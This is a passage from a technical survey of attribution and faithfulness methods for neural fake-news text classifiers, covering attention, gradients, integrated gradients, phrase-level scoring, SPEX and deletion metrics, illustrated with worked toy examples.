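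Part of that rise comes from how Jain and Wallace computed the gradients. They held the attention weights fixed, so a word encoded without context could influence the output only in proportion to its own weight. Low agreement in the recurrent network also doesn't show which of the two rankings is wrong.

To test whether different weights give different predictions, they kept the word vectors and the last layer fixed and changed only the weights. They shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. They also searched for "adversarial" weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while leaving the prediction almost unchanged. Shuffling often made little difference, and they could very often find adversarial weights. In one negative film review, "waste" had the highest original weight. Shuffling the weights changed the output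 by a median of 0.006, and adversarial weights that were highest on "was" gave the same prediction as the originals.

The formula for the log-odds shows how this can happen. A recurrent network carries information along the text, so many word vectors may contain the same evidence. If θ · hᵢ is between 3.9 and 4.1 for every word, any attention weights that sum to 1 give log-odds in that range, and therefore the same verdict.

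#### Erasing weights

*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) erased attention weights instead of rearranging them. Serrano and Smith set the weight of a word or sentence to 0, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and ran the last layer again. Their classifiers sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating. In networks whose last attention layer assigns weights to sentences, erasing the sentence with the most attention usually changed the output more than erasing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of the texts in each of the four datasets, neither erasure changed the predicted class.

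They then erased items in ranked order, from the top, until the predicted class changed. Ranking by attention often required fewer erasures than a random order. Ranking by gradient, here the rate at which the winning class's probability changes with each attention weight, usually required fewer still. In every network with an encoder (the part that mixes context into the word vectors), the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures than the attention ranking on at least 1.6 times as many texts as it needed more. Ranking by the gradient multiplied by the attention weight often did slightly better again. That fits the headline example, where a word's exact contribution to the log-odds is its attention weight αᵢ multiplied by the derivative of the log-odds with respect to αᵢ, which is θ · hᵢ.

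Serrano and Smith also varied the encoder. With recurrent encoders that covered the whole text, they often had to erase a large share of the words before the predicted class changed. Convolutional encoders, which combine each word only with its close neighbours, needed fewer erasures. Without any encoder, attention ranked words about as well as gradients did, or better. These results support the idea that recurrent networks spread evidence over many word vectors, so a highlight on one word may reflect information from another.

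#### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's correlations convincing but rejected their argument from altered weights. A trained network computes its weights for all texts with the same parameters, but Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text, without showing that any network would produce them. A binary classifier reduces a film review of 179 words to a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights produce the same number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also see attention as offering an explanation, though not necessarily the only one.

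In their own experiments, they retrained the network, first with all attention weights fixed at the same value to test whether it needed attention at all. Its F1 score fell only from 96.4 to 96.0 on the business and world news, but from 77.5 to 70.6 when the task was to recognise diabetes from hospital records. They conclude that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Of the fake-news detectors above, 3HAN passes this preliminary test, since Singhania and colleagues found it more accurate than a version that averaged its vectors.

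Wiegreffe and Pinter next trained the same network with eight random seeds to see how much attention varies without deliberate manipulation. The weights were surprisingly stable on short sentences from film reviews. On medical records without a diabetes diagnosis, they varied so much between seeds that Jain and Wallace's altered weights looked less remarkable.

They also trained complete adversarial networks with the loss

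TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

The first term is the difference between the predictions of the adversary a and the original network b. The second rewards the adversary for distributing its attention differently, and λ sets the size of the reward. On long film reviews, one such adversary matched the original's F1 score, and its predictions differed by only 0.014 on average, although its attention was substantially different (a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.405, out of a maximum of 0.693). But its attention weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found for each text separately.

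Finally, they tested whether attention weights would help a simpler network that processes each word without its context. They gave this network fixed weights from various sources and trained the rest of it. These are its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 40.4 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 86.3 |
| Learned by the simple network | 69.9 | 92.0 | 81.7 | 88.8 |
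| Original attention network | 75.3 | 93.1 | 82.4 | 90.5 |
| Adversarial network | 50.3 | 93.2 | 59.2 | 70.0 |

The simple network did better with the original weights than with its own on all four tasks, but did badly with the adversarial weights on three. So attention weights aren't arbitrary, and they do identify words that help to predict the label. But this is mainly evidence about the words and the task. Faithfulness concerns the network the weights came from, and that network might have made the same predictions without them, even if they help a second network. The reply also doesn't overturn the shuffling result, which shows that the last layer of a trained network can give nearly the same output wherever the attention goes.

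The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that the answer depends on whether one wants plausible or faithful explanations, and that adversarial networks are a reason for caution when looking for a single faithful explanation.

#### Manipulated attention, and later use

*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) shows that a developer can manipulate a model's attention weights with little loss of accuracy. In a human study, the manipulated weights convinced people that a model biased against gender minorities did not rely on gender. A developer could presumably hide a fake-news classifier's reliance on a publisher's name in the same way, so attention weights are poor evidence in an audit when the developer has an interest in the result.

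Many researchers responded by trying to improve attention as an explanation. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists guided training, sparser weights and corrections for the size of the vectors that the weights multiply. It also mentions researchers who asked why anyone should worry about attention when other importance measures exist. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) cites Wiegreffe and Pinter among those who showed that attention can be a robust explanation in certain cases.

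Researchers still use attention to explain predictions despite the criticism. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a model that predicts which laws apply to a court case and explains its predictions by the attention on each sentence. The paper cites Jain and Wallace but adopts the reply's position that attention offers partial transparency. It then tests whether removing the sentences with the most attention changes the predictions. This is a sensible use of attention, because picking candidates this way takes little computation and the test itself doesn't depend on attention.

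It is less clear how much of the 2019 evidence applies to fake-news classifiers built on BERT. Jain and Wallace, Serrano and Smith, and Wiegreffe and Pinter did not test transformers, which have many layers, each with several sets of attention weights. Serrano and Smith warn that such designs could behave differently. But the reasons for caution also apply to transformers, because word vectors still take in information from their context and attention weights still have no sign.

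### Convolution windows

A convolutional network's log-odds can be divided exactly among phrases. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (2019) describes the standard design, in which the network keeps only each filter's highest value in the text (max-pooling) and passes these values to one or more final layers. According to *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets* (2020), a filter's value for a window of words is the scalar product of the filter's weights and the words' embeddings, with negative results set to 0.

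O’Brien, Latessa and colleagues (2018), in *The Language of Fake News*, used this design to find the phrases behind each verdict. Their fake articles came from the Kaggle dataset labelled by BS Detector, and their real ones from The Guardian and The New York Times. They removed traces of the source such as "Share on Facebook", as well as dates, digits and authors' names, which left 16,400 articles. Their network has 128 filters, each three words wide, so every filter responds to trigrams. If aⱼ is the highest value of filter j anywhere in the article, the final layer computes

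z = b + Σ wⱼaⱼ

To explain a verdict, O'Brien and colleagues rank the filters by wⱼaⱼ and select 20 per article. They then trace each selected filter's aⱼ back to the window that produced it and highlight the three words in that window.

Their network has separate outputs for "fake" and "real", each with its own weights, and they rank the filters for each output. The log-odds are the difference between the two outputs, so a filter's effect on the verdict depends on its "fake" weight minus its "real" weight. A filter that adds 2 to both outputs could rank near the top for both, yet it has no effect on the log-odds. Subtracting the weights before ranking avoids this problem.

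With that correction, the contributions and the constant b add up exactly to the log-odds. Each window's score is the sum of the contributions from the filters for which it gives the highest value, or 0 if there are none. An article of 750 words has 748 three-word windows, and at most 128 of them can have a nonzero score. The sum is exact only because a single linear layer follows the max-pooling. Developers sometimes add hidden layers there, and then wⱼaⱼ no longer measures a contribution to the log-odds.

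#### Why contributions don't predict deletion

Even scores that divide the log-odds exactly don't show how much the log-odds would change if a phrase were missing. Suppose a filter has weight 0.5, its best window has the value 2.0 and its runner-up has 1.8. The best window contributes 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.0. Deleting it lowers the log-odds by only 0.1, because the runner-up takes its place and contributes 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9. The runner-up's original score is 0, even though it can replace most of the best window's contribution.

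Deleting the phrase could change the score by more or less than its contribution, since other filters may also have had their highest values in the deleted words. Deletion also creates new windows, one of which might score higher than any in the original text. The contribution correctly shows where the value came from, but it doesn't measure how much the verdict depends on the phrase.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the network on a new topic instead of running deletion tests. They kept every article that mentions "Trump" out of the training data. The network classified 87.7% of these articles correctly, against 93.5% of new articles on familiar topics. They attribute the gap to topic bias in the training data, but take the 87.7% as evidence that the network had learned language patterns that carry over to new topics.

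That inference seems fair as far as topics go, though the held-out articles come from the same pool of publishers as the training data. The accuracy shows that the network learned something useful, but the description of what it learned is less secure because it depends on a reader's impression of the highlighted phrases. O'Brien and colleagues saw a tendency towards exaggeration and strong words in the phrases from fake articles. Their sample of words that appeared only in highlights from fake articles includes "corruption", "enemy" and "prophecy", but also "mailbox" and "oil".

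#### What the filters detect

*Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (2018) examines the "common wisdom" that each filter detects a particular class of n-grams and that the classification depends on the n-grams that max-pooling selects. But the final layer receives only each filter's highest value, not the n-gram that produced it. If that value is 2.0, the final layer gets the same input from the filter whether the phrase was "secret memo leaked" or something unrelated.

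Max-pooling also selects a highest-scoring window for each filter even when the article contains no phrase that the filter was trained to recognise. *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* considers a threshold t for each filter, below which a value counts as 0, and treats n-grams with low values as probably uninformative. Without such a threshold, a highlight could include phrases that matched a filter poorly, but better than the rest of the article did.

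Average pooling has no single winner. Guélorget, Icard and colleagues (2021), in *Combining vagueness detection with deep learning to identify fake news*, trained a network with three convolutional layers and average pooling on ISOT, the Kaggle dataset and other news. For each position t and class c, they compute a class activation score,

CAM(c, t) = Σₖ w_c^k · F_t^k

where F_t^k is the value of filter k at position t in the last convolutional layer and w_c^k is its weight for class c. The average of these scores over all positions, plus a constant, equals the class's raw score. Unlike attention weights, the scores have a sign.

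However, each score belongs to a position that depends on 13 words, because the network has three layers of filters that are each five words wide. Guélorget and colleagues therefore describe a score as the contribution of a word and its near context. The adjectives and adverbs with the highest average scores include "disgusting", "Orwellian" and "idiotic", which are plausible signs of fake news. But "sociable" ranks first and "stumble" third, and these look more like remnants of social-sharing buttons than the language of fake news. At the other end, "Emily" and "Experian" count strongly towards "legitimate".

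### Gradients

A gradient is the rate at which the log-odds change when one number in the input changes very slightly. Gradients are available for any network trained in the usual way, because training uses them too. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradients for every word in an article of any length.

The embedding of word i consists of many numbers xᵢₖ, each with its own gradient. To get one score per word, gradient times input multiplies each number by its gradient and adds up the products:

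scoreᵢ = Σₖ xᵢₖ · ∂f/∂xᵢₖ

For logistic regression, the gradient times the input is each n-gram's weight times its value, so the scores and the constant add up to the log-odds. For O'Brien and colleagues' network, this method divides each winning window's contribution among its three words. A word's share is the dot product of its embedding and the part of the filter that covers it, times the filter's weight. The shares add up to the window's full contribution, apart from the network's constants, but the runner-up windows still add nothing to the scores.

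Interactions cause more trouble. We can write the toy classifier as

f = x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 2x₂x₃

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1 if "breaking", "secret" and "memo" are present and 0 if they are absent. At the full headline, the gradients are 1, 2.5 and 2. These are also the scores, since every input is 1. They are the same as the omission scores and count the interaction twice in the same way.

Gradient times input makes the opposite error when words are redundant. In the earlier example, a website's name and the code fragment "apos" each raise the log-odds to 3, and having both adds nothing. The function 3(x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂) has these values. Its gradients are 0 when both are present, so gradient times input gives each a score of 0, as omission does.

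#### Changing the backward pass

Some methods alter the calculation that runs backward through the network. *Learning Explanations from Language Data* (Harbecke, Schwarzenberg and Alt, 2018) applied one of them, PatternAttribution, to a convolutional network with 150 bigram filters that classified product reviews as positive or negative. The method comes from image recognition and is based on the observation that some of a model's weights only cancel noise. For example, a classifier might subtract a multiple of an article's length from its count of exclamation marks, because longer articles contain more of them. Length then has a negative weight even if fake and real articles are equally long.

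PatternAttribution multiplies each weight by a value estimated from the data, which for a linear model is the covariance of the input and the output divided by the variance of the output. If length is unrelated to the corrected count, its covariance is 0 and so is its score. A score of 0 is reasonable if the aim is to find the signal in the data, but it does not describe the model faithfully, because changing the length alone would change the classifier's output.

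Harbecke and colleagues add up the scores over each word's embedding. They report that the highlights fall on bigrams, never on isolated words, and that stop words get small scores. They consider the explanations meaningful, but the highlights fall on pairs partly because a bigram filter passes its score back to both words in its window.

#### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoids double counting by measuring the gradient along a path instead of only at the full text. The path begins at a baseline x′, often a text whose embeddings are all zeros or all padding, and leads in a straight line to the real input x. For each input number,

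IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

where t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real text. A word's score is the sum over the numbers in its embedding. The scores of all words add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the log-odds of the text and of the baseline. This follows from the chain rule: at each point on the path, the products (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ add up to the rate at which f changes with t, and integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change.

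For the toy headline with an empty baseline, every input equals t along the path. The gradient for "breaking" is always 1. For "secret" it is 0.5 + 2t, which averages 1.5, and for "memo" it is 2t, which averages 1. The scores are therefore 1, 1.5 and 1, which add up to 3.5. The two website traces get 1.5 each. In both cases, integrated gradients gives the same scores as Shapley values.

The agreement depends on how the function behaves between 0 and 1, where there are no headlines. If the interaction were 2x₂x₃² instead of 2x₂x₃, the classifier would give the same log-odds for all eight combinations of words, so the Shapley values would stay the same. But integrated gradients would give "secret" 1.17 and "memo" 1.33. In a real network, the points along the path are mixtures of word embeddings and baseline embeddings that generally don't correspond to any text. Integrated gradients doesn't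 delete words, but it still relies on the model's response to inputs unlike its training data.

Software approximates the integral with an average over a number of points, each of which needs its own forward and backward pass. Scores that don't add up to f(x) − f(x′) are a sign of too few points. A correct sum doesn't show that the baseline was a good choice. It also doesn't show that individual scores are right, because lowering the score for "secret" by 1 and raising the score for "memo" by 1 would leave the sum unchanged.

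Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree on an ordinary network with max-pooling. The earlier filter, with weight 0.5 and windows worth 2.0 and 1.8, is an example if the windows share no words, all other windows are worth 0 and the baseline is all zeros. At a fraction t of the way from the baseline to the input, the two windows are worth 2.0t and 1.8t, so the first window has the maximum value along the whole path.

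| Method | Best window | Runner-up | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution wⱼaⱼ | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Deleting the window | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Shapley values | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.0 |

If an article repeats a suspicious claim in slightly different words, the filter's contribution and integrated gradients may highlight only one version, Shapley values highlight both, and deletion scores make both look unimportant.

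## Scoring bigrams and trigrams as units

The simplest way to score a phrase is to add up the scores of its words. For "secret memo" in the toy headline, omission gives 2.5 + 2 = 4.5. But deleting the whole phrase from "breaking secret memo" lowers the log-odds by only 2.5, from 3.5 to 1. The sum is larger because, as before, it counts the interaction between the two words twice.

Shapley values add up to the right total here (1.5 + 1 = 2.5), but they can still misrepresent the words. Suppose another classifier lowers the log-odds by 1 for "true" alone, ignores "not" alone, and raises them by 2 for the whole phrase "not true". The Shapley values are 1.5 for "not" and 0.5 for "true". A highlight would colour "true" as weak evidence that the text is fake, although the word on its own counts towards "real". *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) gives a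 similar example from sentiment analysis, where omission marks "interesting" as a negative word in "not interesting" because removing it makes the text less negative.

Three quantities are easy to confuse here. For a phrase made of words a and b, one is the sum of the word scores, and another is the removal effect, the fall in the log-odds when both words go. The third is the interaction,

f(ab) − f(a) − f(b) + f(neither)

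where the letters show which of the two words remain and the rest of the text stays the same. For "secret memo" with "breaking" present, this is 3.5 − 1.5 − 1 + 1 = 2.

| Pair | Sum of omission scores | Removal effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| secret, memo | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| breaking, secret | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| breaking, memo | 3 | 3 | 0 |

In every row, the interaction equals the sum of the omission scores minus the removal effect, as it does for any two words and any classifier. The removal effect measures how much the verdict depends on the phrase, and the interaction measures whether the model treats the words differently when they occur together. A phrase can have one without the other. For example, if "not" cancelled "true", so that "not true" left the log-odds at 0, the removal effect would be 0 and the interaction 1.

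### Removing a window of words

The most direct way to score every bigram is to remove words 1 and 2, put them back, remove words 2 and 3, and so on. A text of L words has L − 1 bigrams and L − 2 trigrams, so scoring both in a 750-word article takes 1,498 runs of the classifier, including one on the full text. Another 750 runs, each with one word removed, give the interaction for every bigram. This method keeps the rest of the article fixed and doesn't average over multiple runs, so anyone can check a score by repeating two runs.

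The scores are harder to compare because neighbouring windows overlap. In the toy headline, removing "breaking secret" has a larger effect than removing "secret memo", although "breaking" and "secret" don't interact. Removing "breaking secret" takes away the point for "breaking" and breaks up the phrase "secret memo". The removal effects of the two bigrams add up to 6, while the whole headline has only 3.5 points. In a longer text, one strong word raises the scores of two bigrams and three trigrams, so a list of the top ten trigrams may contain the same effect three times.

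One way to avoid duplicates is to remove the top phrase permanently and score the remaining text again. On the toy headline, however, this method selects "breaking secret" and then gives "memo" a score of 0, while ranking by interaction finds "secret memo" immediately. Logistic regression on n-grams has a related problem because it splits credit between a word and the bigrams that contain it.

Longer phrases also tend to score higher because removing them deletes more text. The trigram "breaking secret memo" has a removal effect of 3.5, but its three-way interaction, the part that no word or pair accounts for, is 0. Dividing the removal effect by the number of words overcorrects. "Secret" then scores 2.5, "secret memo" 1.25 and the trigram 1.17, so both phrases rank below a word they contain. Ranking bigrams only against bigrams and trigrams only against trigrams is fairer, as is comparing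 a phrase with random phrases of the same length from the same article.

Some methods remove n-grams without scoring them. *LeDoFAN* (2025) is a transformer-based detector for long fake-news documents that processes each document in windows and uses "N-gram expulsion". Its abstract describes expulsion as a way to manage similar words during classification and lists explainable AI as a separate step. If expelled n-grams never reach the classifier, no attribution method can give them a meaningful score. The paper reports an F1 score of 0.3492, with a gain of 2.1% on long documents, and calls this state of the art. At that level of performance, even a perfectly faithful explanation would often explain a wrong verdict.

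### Splitting the network's values

Contextual decomposition scores a phrase without removing anything. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, developed it for LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a type of recurrent network. The method splits every vector h inside the network into β, which comes from the phrase alone, and γ, which involves other words. Jin and colleagues describe the steps:

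1. At the input, the words of the phrase go into β and all other words into γ. A linear layer processes the two parts separately, and the method keeps the layer's constant ζ apart.
2. Where the network multiplies two vectors, products of β with β or with a constant stay in β. Every product that involves γ goes into γ.
3. At a non-linear function σ, the phrase's new part is β′ = ½[σ(β + γ + ζ) − σ(γ + ζ)] + ½[σ(β + ζ) − σ(ζ)].
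4. The last layer's weights convert the final β into the phrase's score.

The third step averages the phrase's effect over two cases, one with the other words' contribution and one without it. This is a Shapley value for a game with two players, the phrase and everything else. The text itself stays fixed. According to *Beyond Word Importance*, the method scores words, phrases and interactions. Murdoch and colleagues used sentiment labels for phrases to show that it could extract both positive and negative negations from an LSTM.

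β is supposed to come from the phrase alone, but the formula for β′ includes γ, so the score also depends on the surrounding words. If σ is the hyperbolic tangent, β is 1 and ζ is 0, then β′ is 0.48 when γ is 1 and 0.76 when γ is −1. Jin and colleagues object to this dependence because they want to compare a phrase's score with the scores its parts have on their own. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020), which builds on the method, treats the decomposition as an approximation and identifies how credit is divided between a phrase and its interactions as another source of error.

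### Changing the neighbours

Jin and colleagues' own method, sampling and occlusion, averages over the words around the phrase:

1. A language model trained on the classifier's training texts proposes new words for the ten positions next to the phrase.
2. The classifier scores this altered text twice, once with the phrase and once with padding in its place.
3. After 20 such samples, the average difference is the phrase's score.

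The neighbouring words vary while the phrase and the more distant words stay fixed. Each phrase needs 40 runs, so scoring all the bigrams in a 750-word article takes about 30,000 runs.

Varying the neighbouring words makes it possible to compare a phrase with its parts. Suppose the language model samples "memo" next to "secret" one time in ten, and "secret" next to "memo" equally often. "Secret" then scores 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, "memo" scores 0.2 and "secret memo" still scores 2.5. The phrase exceeds the sum of its parts by 1.6, fairly close to the true interaction of 2. With omission, the same subtraction gives 2.5 − 4.5 = −2, which has the wrong sign.

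To test the method, Jin and colleagues compared phrase scores with people's sentiment ratings of phrases in film reviews. They hadn't used these ratings to train the classifiers. These are the correlations:

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling and occlusion | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| SHAP with integrated gradients | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Classifier reads the phrase alone | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Padding in place of the phrase | 0.41 | 0.49 |
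| Contextual decomposition | 0.31 | 0.47 |

Sampling and occlusion clearly does best on BERT, but on the LSTM it does no better than giving the classifier the phrase alone. The test also partly measures plausibility, because the ratings describe how people understand the phrases. If a classifier gets a phrase wrong, a faithful score will differ from the rating and lower the correlation. The test would be hard to repeat for fake news because there is no sensible way to rate how fake "secret memo" is.

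Averaging also makes the score independent of context, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that such a score describes the model's general behaviour towards a phrase. The effect of removing the phrase from a particular article is probably a better guide to why the classifier flagged that article.

### Cutting the text where the interaction is weakest

The methods described so far require someone to choose which phrases to score. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) introduced HEDGE, which finds phrases by dividing the text. It measures the interaction between the pieces on either side of every possible cut and cuts where the interaction is lowest. It then repeats this on the resulting pieces until only single words remain.

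In the toy headline, a cut after "breaking" separates two pieces whose interaction is 3.5 − 1 − 2.5 + 0 = 0. For a cut before "memo", the interaction is 3.5 − 1.5 − 0 + 0 = 2. HEDGE cuts where the interaction is weaker, so it cuts after "breaking" and keeps "secret memo" together until the next step.

With more than two pieces, the interaction between a and b may depend on which others are present. HEDGE uses the Shapley interaction index, which averages over the possibilities:

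I(a, b) = Σ [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 2)! / (M − 1)! ] · [ f(S ∪ {a, b}) − f(S ∪ {a}) − f(S ∪ {b}) + f(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S of the other pieces, and M is the total number of pieces. If three words add 3 points only when all are present, the interaction between two of them is 3 when measured in the full text, where the third word is present, and 0 when measured with everything else removed. The index averages the two values, giving 1.5.

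Using all the sets would take too many runs, so Chen and colleagues vary only nearby pieces. Their formula replaces the rest of the text with padding. They also use probabilities, which creates interactions that are absent in log-odds. For example, "Breaking" and "secret memo" have an interaction of −0.18 in probability but 0 in log-odds. Either scale gives the same cut in the toy headline. But the rule selects the lowest value, even if another is closer to zero, so it tends to separate pieces that duplicate each other.

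The resulting hierarchy can explain errors that word scores don't. On a film review containing "never fails", BERT combined the two words and correctly predicted a positive review, while an LSTM missed the interaction and predicted incorrectly. The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) contrasts HEDGE's explanation of the LSTM with one from agglomerative contextual decomposition, which merges adjacent words from the bottom up and didn't reveal the missed interaction. Chen and colleagues also tried merging from the bottom up and found it performed worse. They attribute this to the many small pieces at the start, which produce larger errors that then accumulate.

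HEDGE scores each piece by running the classifier on that piece alone and subtracting the highest probability of any other class from the probability of the predicted class. This again favours long phrases. In the toy example, "secret memo" scores 0.85 and the full headline scores 0.94. Chen and colleagues found that the top-scoring pieces could be very long, and they limited pieces to five words for a study with human readers.

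They also tested whether the words in the top piece belonged together by moving them to random positions in the text and measuring how much the predicted probability fell. On short film reviews, it fell by 0.124 for BERT but only 0.020 for the LSTM and 0.016 for a convolutional network. They infer that BERT relies more on context. This is plausible, but inserting words at random also breaks up other phrases, which may account for part of the fall.

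### Words that are far apart

Methods that divide a text into adjacent pieces can't represent an interaction between a word in the headline and one in the last paragraph. *PE* (2024) makes this criticism of HEDGE and lists a later method, HE, that allows such combinations but is slow. Scoring them is difficult because there are so many. A text of L words has L − 1 bigrams but L(L − 1)/2 pairs of words, so a 750-word article has 749 bigrams, 280,875 pairs and about 70 million sets of three words.

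Methods that check every combination up to a given size have been practical for texts of about 20 words. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, raised this to about 1,000 by assuming that only a few combinations affect the output much. SPEX masks many words at a time, in patterns taken from an error-correcting code, which lets a receiver recover a message from a noisy signal. Each important combination changes the output in its own pattern of pluses and minuses across the masks, and an algorithm decodes this pattern to identify the words in the combination. SPEX averages over masks spread across all possible masks, while omission keeps most of the text in place.

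SPEX finds the pair "never fails" in "Her acting never fails to impress", while methods that score single words give "never" and "fails" positive credit separately. SPEX can also find interactions between whole sentences. In one set of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was between exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary to answer a question. On film reviews and two question-answering datasets, SPEX predicted the models' outputs on randomly masked texts up to 20% better than methods that ignore interactions. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail if many combinations matter.

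SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for a text of 100 words, far fewer than the 79 million combinations of up to five words but too many for a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut the number by a factor of ten. They mask random sets of words, train decision trees to predict the model's output from which words remain, and extract the interactions from the trees. About 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

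ProxySPEX works because strong interactions rarely occur alone. When Butler and colleagues took the strongest combinations and dropped one word at a time, more than 80% of the smaller combinations were also among the strongest. Decision trees are good at finding such nested patterns. But some of this nesting is produced automatically by the Fourier transform that SPEX and ProxySPEX use to represent a model, which compares outputs across all masks. In the toy classifier, the 2 points for "secret memo" produce terms of size 0.5 for both the pair and "memo", although "memo" does nothing by itself. A strong term for a single word therefore doesn't mean that the word has an effect of its own.

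Scoring a news article still takes many model runs. In their tests, Butler and colleagues used at least 2n·log₂(n) masks for n words, or about 14,300 runs for 750 words, nearly three times LIME's default. They use "faithfulness" more narrowly than usual, to mean how well the explanation predicts the model's output on randomly masked texts. These texts lack about half of their words, so a good result is weaker evidence of how the model processes the full article.

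### From pieces of words to pieces of evidence

Scoring a bigram in a transformer first requires deciding what counts as a word. BERT-type models split rare words into several tokens, and the attribution method may score each token separately. Removal methods should mask all of a word's tokens together, since masking only one leaves a fragment of the word. Scores that add up to the prediction, such as Shapley values or integrated gradients, should be summed within each word to preserve the total.

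Averaging token scores instead of summing them can change how passages rank. If one token in a 20-token passage scores 2 and the others score 0, the passage totals 2 and averages 0.1. A two-token passage with 0.4 for each token totals only 0.8, but it ranks higher by average, at 0.4. Bussotti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Role of Evidence in Data-Driven Fact-Checking*, averaged token scores when they compared LIME and SHAP with integrated gradients and another method that works inside the network. LIME and SHAP did better on the one dataset and model tested, but the averaging may have contributed to the difference.

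Bussotti and colleagues avoid the problem in their main experiments by treating each piece of evidence as one feature. The systems they explain are fact-checking verifiers, which receive a claim and some sentences or table cells and decide whether this evidence supports or refutes the claim. LIME and SHAP remove different sets of evidence pieces and leave the claim unchanged. There are far fewer pieces than words, so the usual 500 samples cover a much larger share of the possible combinations. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, even 500 samples required too much computation, so they used 100.

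They then tested whether the scores could separate useful evidence from irrelevant material. For each combination of dataset, verifier and method, they set a threshold using 100 training examples. SHAP was more accurate than LIME in 62% of the comparisons. LIME and SHAP did better than the built-in evidence selector of one verifier, GFCE, in 13 of 15 comparisons. Irrelevant pieces were easier to identify than useful ones.

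Human annotators decided which evidence counted as useful, so these results don't directly measure faithfulness. If a verifier ignores a decisive sentence, a faithful method should give that sentence a low score, and the test would count this as a mistake.

The part of the prediction that LIME and SHAP don't assign to any evidence may be more informative. When a RoBERTa-based verifier classified a claim as refuted, most of the score came from useful evidence. When it classified a claim as supported, the evidence contributed little. Bussotti and colleagues suggest that the verifier may label a claim "supported" whenever it detects no evidence against it. They caution that the unassigned part combines the claim's influence with the model's default tendencies.

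Their scores still treat each piece of evidence separately. If two sentences refute a claim only together, LIME and SHAP divide the credit between them, as they do for "secret" and "memo", and the two scores don't show that the verifier needed both.

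## Testing scores by deleting words

The usual way to test whether scores are faithful is to delete the highest-scoring words. If the classifier relied on them, its predicted probability should fall when they are removed and stay high when only they are kept. The test needs only a few extra runs per text, and nobody has to judge the highlights by eye. But the result depends on how many words the tester deletes, what replaces them and what the tester compares the fall with. The published tests on fake-news classifiers don't specify all of these choices.

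### The deletion metrics

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined the two standard metrics for a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each label. Let m(x) be the probability of the class that the classifier predicts for the full text x, and let r be the top-scored words. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

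Both formulas use the class the model predicts for the full text, even if it predicts a different class for the shortened text. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good.

The classifier gives the toy headline "breaking secret memo" a 0.97 probability of being fake. Removing "secret" lowers the probability to 0.73, and this drop of 0.24 is the word's comprehensiveness. Keeping only "secret" lowers it from 0.97 to 0.62, and this drop of 0.35 is the word's sufficiency. Keeping "secret memo" gives 0.92, a sufficiency of 0.05, so the phrase alone nearly reproduces the original probability.

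The two metrics can disagree about which word is best. Comprehensiveness ranks "secret" first, because deleting it also breaks up the phrase. Sufficiency, where lower is better, ranks "breaking" first, because that word alone gives 0.73 and so scores 0.24, against 0.35 for "secret". Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) note in *DeepFaith* that different metrics often give conflicting results. They collect ten metrics and prove, in effect, that scores which rank every possible deletion correctly by its impact would be optimal on all ten. No such scores exist for the toy classifier, because one fixed number per word can't reproduce the order of its deletions both with and without "memo". Deleting "secret" lowers the log-odds more than deleting "breaking" does (2.5 against 1), but deleting "secret" and "memo" lowers them less than deleting "breaking" and "memo" (2.5 against 3).

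The number of words to delete is arbitrary, so testers often try several numbers and average the losses. The result is called the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. Others delete one word at a time. If p⁰ is the original probability and pⁱ the probability after i deletions, then

AOPC = (1/m) Σ (p⁰ − pⁱ)

where the sum runs over the m deletions. For the toy headline, omission ranks "secret" first, "memo" second and "breaking" third. Deleting the words in that order costs 0.24, 0.24 and 0.47, which averages 0.32. The average over all six possible orders is also 0.32. The omission scores are exactly right about single deletions, yet here they do no better than a random order, because "memo" has no effect once "secret" is gone.

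Another metric counts how many of the highest-scoring words a tester must delete before the verdict flips, meaning that the probability crosses 50%. A lower count indicates better scores. The toy headline never flips, because even an empty headline has a probability of exactly 50%, so the tester has to state how the average handles such texts.

#### Comparing with random words

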